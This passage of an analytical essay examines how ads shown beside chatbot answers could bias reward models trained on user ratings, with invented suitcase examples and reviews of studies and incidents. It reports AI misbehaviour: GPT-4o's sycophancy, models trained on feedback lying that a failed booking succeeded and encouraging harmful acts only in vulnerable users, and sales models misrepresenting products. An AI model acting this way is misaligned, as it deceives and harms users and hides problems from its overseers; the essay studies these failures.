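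The last term is the advertisement's effect on the rating, which the reward model attributes to the text. If advertisements tend to appear under answers that recommend a certain suitcase, and they make a thumbs-up more likely, the reward model will score that recommendation higher than its quality warrants.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers, so it learns from their ratings to say less about a grant for low-income students. They prove that squared-error training averages over the hidden context, which they regard as a fairly graceful failure. But in their model, the probability of a given hidden context is the same for every answer. An advertisement can be more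 likely after one answer than after another, and then even the average is biased.

How often advertisements appear varies with the text. If it didn't, every score would shift by the same amount and the ranking of responses would stay the same. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found advertisements on about 13 per cent of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses, but on 6.7 per cent of those about games. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that the marketing-software company SE Ranking found them on 26 per cent of more than 50,000 commercial prompts.

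A bias towards a particular product requires the chance of an advertisement to differ between possible answers to the same question. If the chance varies only by topic, every answer about luggage scores higher, whichever suitcase it recommends, and the assistant doesn't choose what the user asks. Differences between topics can still be enough to create a general bias towards buying, because an assistant can steer a conversation about poor sleep towards mattresses, where advertisements are presumably more common.

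### Confounding and mediation

OpenAI matches advertisements partly to a user's past chats, which can also affect ChatGPT's answers. Someone who has been reading about one luggage brand may therefore get both a recommendation and an advertisement for it. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the answer's context and the user's reaction, making the reaction a misleading measure of the answer's quality. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do.

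*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the problem as a difference between p(y | x, a), the distribution of outcomes y recorded after action a in context x, and p(y | x, do(a)), the distribution of outcomes that would follow if someone imposed that action.

The answer can also trigger the advertisement, as when recommending a hard-shell suitcase brings up a matching offer. Statisticians call this mediation. The formula for s(x) is the same, but the remedy is different. Assigning answers to users at random would remove confounding but not mediation, because recommending the suitcase does cause more thumbs-up through the advertisement. To separate the answer's own effect from the advertisement's, the company would have to vary the advertisements.

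### Two equally good suitcases

Suppose suitcases A and B are equally good, and the assistant recommends each in half of its answers. An advertisement follows 90 per cent of the answers recommending A and 10 per cent of those recommending B. Users react positively 70 per cent of the time when there is an advertisement and 50 per cent when there isn't. These numbers are invented, and deliberately extreme. The log would show:

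A: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%

B: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%

The 16-point gap is λ (20 points) multiplied by the difference in advertising rates (0.8). None of it comes from the suitcases.

The developer now trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution to this problem: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(s/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. For two answers, this becomes:

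new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B) × e^((s(A) − s(B)) / β)

If the split starts even and the weight is 0.1, the ratio is e^(0.16/0.1) = e^1.6, or about 4.95. The assistant then recommends A in 4.95/5.95 of its answers, about 83 per cent. Without the sellers' payments there would have been no advertisements, both suitcases would have scored 50 per cent, and the split would have stayed even. The commercial bias, by the test for it, is therefore about 33 percentage points.

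The result is sensitive to the weight. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.1, A would reach only 54 per cent. The result also depends on the starting point, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out for preference learning in general. With the weight at 0.1, an assistant that had recommended A in 5 per cent of its answers would move to about 21 per cent, and one that had never recommended A would still not recommend it.

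A trial on real users could make this look like an improvement. If advertisements kept following the two recommendations at the same rates as before, they would appear under 77 per cent of the new model's answers, up from 50, and positive reactions would rise from 60 to 65 per cent. The assistant would look more popular to the team, although its advice would be no better. Users who saw no advertisements would like the old and new models equally.

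### When advertisements lower approval

Suppose instead that advertisements irritate people, and positive reactions fall to 40 per cent when one appears. A now gets positive reactions 41 per cent of the time (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50%), and B gets them 49 per cent of the time. The same training reduces A's share to about 31 per cent. A's seller is worse off, and so is a user for whom A would have been the better choice.

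People's stated views on advertising suggest that λ is negative for ratings. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of 48 people in April 2025, in which 64.6 per cent called advertisements in AI responses unacceptable and 4.2 per cent called them acceptable. The sample was small, and the survey took place before ChatGPT carried advertisements. In the user study in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), disclosing the advertising lowered people's trust and made them less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. However, OpenAI reports no effect on trust and few dismissals, which suggests that λ may be close to zero for the labelled boxes it uses, at least on average.

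The sign of λ also depends on which reaction the developer records. It must be positive for clicks on advertisements, because users can only click advertisements they are shown. It is probably positive for purchases too, as long as the company can trace them. For thumbs-up ratings it could vary by subject, because advertisements are more relevant in some subjects than in others. SE Ranking classed 2.6 per cent of the advertisements in its pets category as unrelated to the prompt, but more than half of those in relationships and in news and politics. If irrelevant advertisements annoy people and relevant ones please them, the same reward model could learn to favour advertised dog food and avoid advertised dating apps.

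An advertisement can also change an answer's ratings without changing anyone's opinion of it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a recorded reaction, such as copying an answer, as the product of whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act on it. Suppose 60 per cent of users like an answer and half of those press thumbs-up. If an advertisement draws some of them away, so that only a third press it, the thumbs-up rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, although just as many users like the answer.

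Wang and colleagues tested how much this kind of gap matters by hiding some of the positive labels in three existing datasets. On one dataset, a reward model that counted every missing reaction as dislike explained 55 per cent of the variation in true preferences, while their corrected version explained 79 per cent. On another, the figures were 12 and 31 per cent. The missing reactions were simulated and unrelated to advertising, but the experiment shows that differences in who reacts can distort a reward model considerably.

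### How the training method changes the result

The same log can produce a slight or overwhelming bias, depending on how the developer uses it. The mildest method here is to fine-tune the assistant on the answers that users liked. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) shows that doing this exactly multiplies each answer's old probability by its success rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the suitcase example, A's probability rises from 50 per cent to 0.68/(0.68 + 0.52), or about 57 per cent.

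Russo proves that this procedure never lowers the success rate and that it hardly changes the model when success rates are similar. In his example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and training makes the model choose the better one only half a percentage point more often. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise finds that leaving out the negative examples keeps a model closer to the original. Staying close to the original is useful, but Russo's guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as success. If success meant a click on the advertisement, imitation alone would raise the share of answers recommending A to 90 per cent, because answers recommending B would rarely have an advertisement to click.

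Unlike reward training, imitation can skew the mix of topics the new model is trained on. If advertisements raise approval, conversations with advertisements will be over-represented among the selected examples, so the model will be trained on more shopping questions even if those examples favor no product over another.

The 83 per cent calculated above assumes that a reward model trained on single ratings uses the predicted chance of a thumbs-up as its score. Many reward models instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale the gap between 68 and 52 per cent is 0.67 instead of 0.16, and the same penalty weight would take A above 99 per cent. A weight of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also specifies the scale of the reward.

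Pairwise preferences can be better or worse than single ratings, depending on where the pairs come from. A developer might build them from separate conversations by matching an answer that got a thumbs-up with one that didn't. Among pairs where one answer recommended A and the other B, A would win 66 per cent of the time. The preference formula converts that rate back into a score difference of 0.67. Direct preference optimization with a weight of 0.1 would therefore also push A's share of recommendations above 99 per cent if it ran to its mathematical optimum, though developers usually stop well short of that.

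The bias disappears when the same user compares two answers under the same advertising conditions. If an advertisement appears beneath both drafts or beneath neither, m has the same value for each, and the difference between the expected reactions is:

[q(A) + λm] − [q(B) + λm] = q(A) − q(B)

The advertisement's effect cancels, whatever its size. In the example, users would like A and B at the same rate, 70 per cent with an advertisement and 50 per cent without one, so neither comparison would favour A. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on a similar cancellation, in which a term that depends only on the prompt drops out when the method compares two answers to that prompt.

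| Training method | A's share if advertisements raise approval to 70% | A's share if they lower it to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating well-received answers | 57% | 46% |
| Reward training on single ratings, scored as a probability | 83% | 31% |
| Pairs built from separate conversations | over 99% | 4% |
| Pairs compared under the same advertising conditions | 50% | 50% |

*All figures are calculated from the invented example, starting from an even split. The second and third rows assume a penalty weight of 0.1 and training to the optimum.*

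The cancellation works only if the advertisement adds the same amount to both answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of the prompt rarely have such a simple effect, and the same may be true of advertisements. An advertisement for suitcase A beneath both drafts might make the draft recommending A look better supported, or make it look paid for. Either reaction would leave a difference after the subtraction.

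"The same conditions" must also include the advertisement's position and labelling. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the question, answer and advertisement fixed, varied only where in the response the advertisement appeared, and collected 18,576 human judgements. People tended to prefer placements that made the advertisement less visible, and a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference towards the end of the response. A small language model trained on these judgements predicted new ones better than eight leading models did without such training, so training can pick up a pattern in how people react to advertising. These advertisements were inside the response, where they probably affect its rating more than they would in a separate box.

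When the two answers in a pair are shown under different conditions, comparisons can exaggerate a tiny effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pairwise training ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking does not reflect how strongly people prefer the winner. For example, users might consider the suitcases equal but always choose an answer with an advertisement over one without, because they like it very slightly more. If advertisements were assigned to each draft separately, at the 90 and 10 per cent rates above, A would win 90 per cent of comparisons, however slight that preference was.

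### What causal reward models can remove

Some recent methods aim to make reward models ignore features that shouldn't affect the score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine an answer's true reward from spurious ones such as length, and filters out the spurious ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) surveys similar methods, including adding training examples that break the link between a spurious feature and the rating.

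These methods are harder to apply to brands than to length. A developer can reasonably decide not to reward length in itself, but a reward model that ignored the brand of the suitcase could not learn that one brand's wheels fall off. The developer would need to remove the influence of the advertisement, which isn't in the text.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting missing information with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects the ratings. When they combined ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the share of variation that the text could explain fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets. The method might alert a developer to a problem, but it wouldn't identify advertising as the cause.

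### Is the effect too small to matter?

Outsiders have observed nothing close to the 90 and 10 per cent in the example. SE Ranking found that the advertiser's brand appeared in only 4.44 per cent of the answers above its advertisements. The formula uses a slightly different figure, which is how often an advertisement follows an answer that names the brand. Still, SE Ranking's finding suggests that the advertising system responds only weakly to the brands in the answer.

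In a more modest case, advertisements follow 28 per cent of answers recommending A and 24 per cent of those recommending B, and raise approval by five percentage points. The difference in scores is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, and reward training with a weight of 0.1 raises A's share of recommendations from 50 to 50.5 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about a million ratings for each suitcase to tell that difference in scores from chance, compared with about 150 in the original example. For most individual products, ordinary noise in the ratings would matter more than this effect.

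The objection therefore holds when λ multiplied by the difference in advertising rates is small compared with the penalty weight. It is much weaker for purchases and clicks, where λ can be large. It is also weaker for a general tendency to recommend products, because every conversation about a product adds evidence for the same pattern, so a million relevant ratings is no longer a lot to collect.

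### Would other training data swamp it?

Developers also train on paid comparisons and on conversations without advertisements. These data dilute the bias in proportion to their share of the ratings on the relevant question. If 90 per cent of the ratings for each suitcase came from users who saw no advertisements, the gap would shrink from 16 points to 1.6, and A would end at 54 per cent instead of 83.

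However, a million ratings of Python code would teach a reward model little about suitcase recommendations. The data need overlap, meaning the same kinds of answer both with and without advertisements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of overlap with two groups of simulated raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group rated only its own type of prompt, all three reward models they tried had just under 55 per cent accuracy on the other type, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy improved as the two groups' prompts overlapped more, and models designed with the causal structure in mind improved further.

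Another of their experiments suggests that a developer could easily miss the problem. They varied the correlation between two qualities of an answer, truthfulness and following instructions, in the training data. With a correlation of 0.9, the reward model was 67.6 per cent accurate on new examples with the same correlation but only 57.8 per cent accurate on examples with the correlation reversed. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3 and 64.5 per cent. A developer who tested a reward model on held-back ratings from the same log would likewise see good results, because advertisements follow A in those ratings too.

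Other data can outweigh the bias if they include many ad-free ratings of competing product recommendations. Ratings from chats about health or politics would not help.

### Would raters correct it?

The judgements of paid raters who see no advertisements don't depend on λ. If these raters compared answers recommending A and B side by side, they would choose each about half the time, and their ratings would move the assistant back towards recommending each equally often.

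But they would do this only if they saw such pairs. A rater who checks a single answer recommending A would find nothing wrong with it, since A is a good suitcase. The problem is how often the assistant recommends A, which a rater can't see from one answer.

Using language models as raters would make large numbers of comparisons affordable, but Ai and colleagues found them unreliable on advertising. Even the most consistent of the eight models reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the two responses swapped places, and the models' preferences about placement differed systematically from people's. The models might do better on recommendations without advertisements, though they could also favor certain brands.

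Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomised experiments as the gold standard for collecting preferences. These experiments allocate prompts and answers at random across a representative group of people. Such an experiment could correct the bias if it included enough choices between competing products, if it showed those choices without advertisements, and if its ratings counted for more in training than the users' own.

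## What happened when language models were trained on users' reactions

Language models trained on users' reactions have learned to get more of them, and have often also picked up unwanted habits. Companies have seen both effects in products with millions of users. This is good evidence that training turns a change in the logs into a change in behaviour for user reactions in general, but only indirect evidence that it does so for advertising.

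### Learning to earn a reaction

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to get more hearts. They first trained a smaller model on a million past answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on annotators' judgements.

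Han and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much heart reactions counted in training. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the lower weight and by 28 per cent with the higher one. The larger rise, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller rise is less certain, because the researchers treated every message as independent, although one user may have given several hearts.

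Meta had a business reason to want hearts, although they are not revenue. The team chose them partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to come back. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Return visits are harder to predict from a single answer, so hearts are a convenient substitute.

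Meta's later work aimed at engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much active users used them.

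The main reward in this project came from annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging, so most of the gain can't be attributed to users' own reactions. But the messages came largely from real users, and in one test, training on messages sent to the latest model instead of earlier ones raised usage by 10.6 per cent. A company that wants engagement therefore has a practical reason to keep training on its newest logs.

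Sometimes a model learns nothing useful from ratings. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 148,000 ratings from eBay, where shoppers could give one to five stars to the machine translation of a product's title from English into Spanish. Before training on the ratings, the system scored 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training directly on the ratings gave a score of 28.2, and so did training on randomly reassigned ratings.

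Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the shoppers may have been reacting to the picture, the product or the purchase as a whole rather than to the translation. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores didn't correlate with the shoppers' stars, although the experts didn't agree much with one another either.

Ratings that are mostly noise would not teach a model a commercial bias, but ratings that were mostly noise for eBay's translator could still change the behaviour of an assistant that recommends products. The translator had to translate the title it was given, so it couldn't act on a rating that was really about the product. An assistant can respond to poor ratings of a suitcase by recommending a different one.

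eBay's search data worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers stored both, and then rewarded the system for using the shopper's own words. A measure of how well titles matched searches rose to 68 per cent, from 63 per cent for a system trained on the same kind of data without that reward. BLEU barely changed, at 34.5 instead of 34.4. The system mostly got better at the thing that earned the reward.

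### Learning the circumstances of a reaction

In Meta's experiment with hearts, the model said goodbye more often when it was trained on them. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of answers from the version trained without hearts, 2.0 per cent when hearts had a lower weight in training and 2.8 per cent when they had a higher one. The higher-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one.

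This is the closest published parallel to the suitcase example. A user who is about to leave is more likely to give a heart and more likely to receive an answer containing "bye". The user's departure is a confounding factor, but the reward model learned to favor the word. Goodbyes became almost four times as common, although nobody at Meta had asked for them. In the suitcase example, an advertisement beneath an answer could be the confounding factor, with the name of the suitcase in place of "bye".

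The main difference is size. "Bye" was associated with a doubled chance of a heart, while in the modest advertising example, approval was only 0.2 percentage points higher for the favoured suitcase.

Training on hearts had other drawbacks. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4 per cent with the lower weight and 16 per cent with the higher one. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model kept its helpfulness and safety, which is too favourable a description of a 16 per cent drop. They also found that the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

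Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with Meta's characters and decided not to use predictions of users' reactions as a direct reward. People tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. They often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the model that predicted thumbs-up scored wordy answers higher than useful questions. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation.

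They also found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model could therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation, without evaluating the answer. If advertisements please or annoy people mainly in conversations about shopping, a reward model could likewise predict those reactions by detecting that a conversation is about shopping.

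Meta still made limited use of these predictions, as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. It then used the highest-ranked answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. As in the suitcase example, imitating good answers is a milder use of flawed scores than reinforcement learning.

Removing the reward for a behavior may not stop it from becoming more common. Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn a reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Brand names might spread in the same way. If many users typed the name of a sauce they saw in an advertisement, a model trained on those conversations could start to mention the sauce more often, even if doing so did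 not raise the reward model's score.

However, Meta's team corrected several of the habits it measured. When the twelfth version used too many emojis, the team changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data, and later versions used fewer. The rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in the second version to 5.8 per cent in the eighth, while the models also became more engaging. So side effects are avoidable, at least when a company knows what to measure, but a slight preference for one suitcase maker is much harder to think of measuring than emoji use.

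The twelfth version also shows how a reward model can mislead a team. On users' messages, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent, and in the live test usage fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta afterwards treated a figure above 65 per cent as a warning. That rule can catch a model that has been trained too heavily to raise the reward model's scores, but a commercial bias that also pleased users would not necessarily trigger it.

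### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

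The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery. Adding a reward can therefore do harm by weakening an older one, even if the new reward is useful in most conversations.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Unlike Meta with hearts, OpenAI did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The episode is good evidence that training on ratings can go wrong in a major product, but it is limited evidence about the effect of the ratings alone.

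Users' reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company tested it on a small group of users, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, also summarising the investigation, reported that daily and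 weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's own account mentions patterns of use but doesn't specify return visits, so the claim that return visits influenced the release depends on what employees told reporters. If the employees were right, return visits, which are linked to revenue, helped the flattering version get released at a time when ChatGPT carried no advertisements, whatever role the ratings had played in training it. A version that mentioned products more often could have passed the same test.

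Millions of people noticed the flattery within days, but a small preference for one suitcase would be much harder to see. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. The second change is more relevant to commercial bias, but it helps only if somebody notices the bias and raises it.

Some users also become attached to a model that its developer considers flawed. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, colder, according to Fortune (2026). Only about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. But if a company removes a model's habit that people enjoy, the model's ratings may fall, and a team that relies on ratings could easily mistake the correction for a decline in quality.

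### Treating a few users differently

An average can also look good because a model misbehaves with only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small version of Llama 3 and simulated users, whose feedback came from another language model. In each round of training, they collected conversations with the latest version of the Llama model, labelled those that had gone especially well or badly with the users, and made answers like the successful ones more likely.

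In one experiment, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. After training, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

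The design made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise, since their background information portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the effect also appeared when the researchers left out any mention of gullibility and the two groups differed in another way.

A revenue-linked signal might have a similar effect. Suppose 2 per cent of users buy on impulse and can be identified by how they write. A model trained on purchases could learn to recommend an expensive suitcase to them and a sensible one to everybody else. A tester who asked ordinary shopping questions would probably not notice the difference. Nobody has shown this with real purchases, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on average recommendation rates.

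In another, more commercial experiment, simulated users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. Users usually reacted badly to hearing about the failure, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

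A developer who filtered out obvious sales talk might likewise leave a subtler pattern behind. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

These results show what training can do when some users reward bad behaviour, but they do not measure how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable and acknowledge that it does not represent real feedback in every setting. They found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by current standards. The GPT-4o update is better evidence that real users reward some of the same behaviour, though in a milder form.

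### Training on buyers' choices

Purchases are the signal most closely tied to revenue. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches for electronics, using 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. One training method used the more popular pitch as an example for the model to imitate. The other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

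El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products. Simulated customers chose between the two models' pitches, and GPT-4o checked each pitch for claims that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the original model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, popular pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% |
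| Llama, popular pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Qwen, popular pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Qwen, popular pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |

*A model no better than the original would win 50 per cent of contests.*

Misrepresentation increased in all four cases, although the models were told to stick to the facts. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Llama's gain in persuasiveness also appeared with human participants, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent).

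The trade-off was less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Nobody bought anything, and a "sale" meant that one pitch won a contest against another. The 14 per cent rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

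Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms, yet it was hardly better at selling, which is evidence against the idea that the models had to deceive more to sell more. Fine-tuning on its own pitches may simply have made it less careful. El and Zou ran the check for misrepresentation three times and got consistent results, but this tests the judge's reliability, not whether a second round of training would have the same effect. In their parallel experiments on election campaigns and social media, harmful content mostly increased after training, but Llama's disinformation on social media fell.

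The experiment provides little evidence about favouring a brand, because both pitches in every contest were for the same product. Training could teach the model how to sell but not which product to recommend. The experiment is more relevant to a general bias towards encouraging purchases.

### Whether users mark down hidden advertising

People don't seem to give lower ratings to answers that serve a seller when they can't see that the answers are advertising, so ratings may not limit a commercial bias in those cases. In *GenAI Advertising*, also known as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people in the United States a chatbot to use for about half an hour. One version had no advertisements, another wove products into its answers, and a third did the same but added a "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which made six groups.

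The group that used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements gave the highest ratings for credibility, helpfulness and relevance. Better products are unlikely to explain this, because the system picked each product at random from a list of ten for the topic. Specific product names may have made the answers seem more useful. If so, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give higher scores to answers that name more products.

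People's opinions changed once they knew about the advertising, which they described as manipulative and intrusive. But about half of those shown the label didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. A preference learned from old logs would have no label, so users who would object to it if they knew about it would have no reason to press thumbs-down.

Each group had only about 30 people, and participants rated the chatbot once, at the end, instead of rating each answer. The advertisements were also far more frequent than those in ChatGPT, because the system tried to include one whenever a product was even remotely relevant. The results therefore suggest that low ratings can't be relied on to expose hidden advertising, but they don't show that hidden advertising generally improves ratings.

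An automated judge was stricter than the participants. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers to 80 standard questions, the version with advertisements scored lower in every category. Ai and colleagues doubted how well such judges predict people's taste, but detecting that an answer has got worse is a different task. A developer might therefore use an automated judge to catch inserted products that users would miss, though a single reasonable recommendation would still be hard to catch.

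### From chosen rewards to accidental ones

A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that separate advertisements would bias a chat model. In each case, the developer chose a reaction and trained the model to elicit it. Meta trained for heart reactions, El and Zou trained for sales, and Williams and colleagues designed some simulated users to reward bad advice. Nobody would be training ChatGPT to please the companies whose advertisements appear beneath its answers. Those advertisements would affect the training data only by slightly changing ratings collected for another purpose.

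This is a good reply to the experiment with sales pitches, where the aim was to persuade buyers, and to much of the work with simulated users. It is much less convincing about Meta's goodbyes. Meta chose to reward hearts but did not intend to make "bye" more common, which happened because of when people pressed the button. Similarly, nobody wanted a reward model to recognise romantic role-play instead of judging the answer. Accidental patterns in how and when people rate answers can change how a real system behaves, or at least how its reward model scores.

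It is unclear whether advertising would leave a strong enough pattern for a model to learn. The model that predicted hearts was trained on a million examples covering every kind of conversation. If about 2 per cent of them concerned products, as on ChatGPT, only 20,000 examples would cover all the products people asked about. The modest suitcase example needed about a million ratings for each suitcase. A preference for one brand would almost certainly have been too weak to distinguish from random variation, although a developer with billions of ratings might have enough data for a model to learn it.

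A general tendency to recommend products is more plausible at Meta's scale, because all 20,000 examples could contribute to it. Han and colleagues found that hearts were especially common in certain kinds of conversation, including recommendations. They did not report whether the trained model recommended products more often, and had no reason to check.

The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on logs with and without advertisements, but nobody appears to have published one. Ai and colleagues came closest by training a model on people's reactions to advertising, but that model never had to recommend a product.

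## What recommender systems show about feedback loops

If an assistant learned a slight preference for one suitcase, it would recommend that suitcase more often, and those recommendations would make up more of the logs used to train the next model. The preference could then last, or grow with each version. Nobody appears to have tracked this in a chat model, but recommender systems, which choose the films, videos or products people see, have been retrained on their users' reactions for years. Their history partly supports the claim that retraining preserves or enlarges a bias, although most of the evidence for growth comes from simulations.

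### How the cycle creates bias

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the feedback loop into three stages. The system shows people some items, it records how they react, and the developer trains the next version on those records. People can only react to what they see. If a shop never displays a particular suitcase, the shop collects no clicks on it, so the next model has no evidence that anyone would want it.

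Exposure bias makes a missing reaction look like a lack of interest when the user may never have seen the item. Position bias arises because people tend to choose items near the top of a list, whatever their quality. A suitcase may get more clicks in first place than it would in eighth, and a model that ignores position will overrate it. Popularity bias means a system recommends popular items even more often than their popularity warrants, as when a suitcase with 20 per cent of sales gets 40 per cent of the recommendations.

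Feedback on an item also depends on which items appear beside it. Beinke (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, collected choices from real people in a controlled online study and found that showing an item beside more or less popular alternatives could significantly bias later recommendations. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls this competition and distinguishes it from overexposure, where some items appear more often. An assistant that usually listed one suitcase beside two poor ones would likewise collect misleading evidence in favour of that suitcase, even if it listed all three equally often.

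### Simulated loops

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) compared training a recommender once with training it repeatedly. They simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round, and added ten new items every round. On average, the users knew 98 per cent of an item's value to them, but favoured items near the top of the list. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable.

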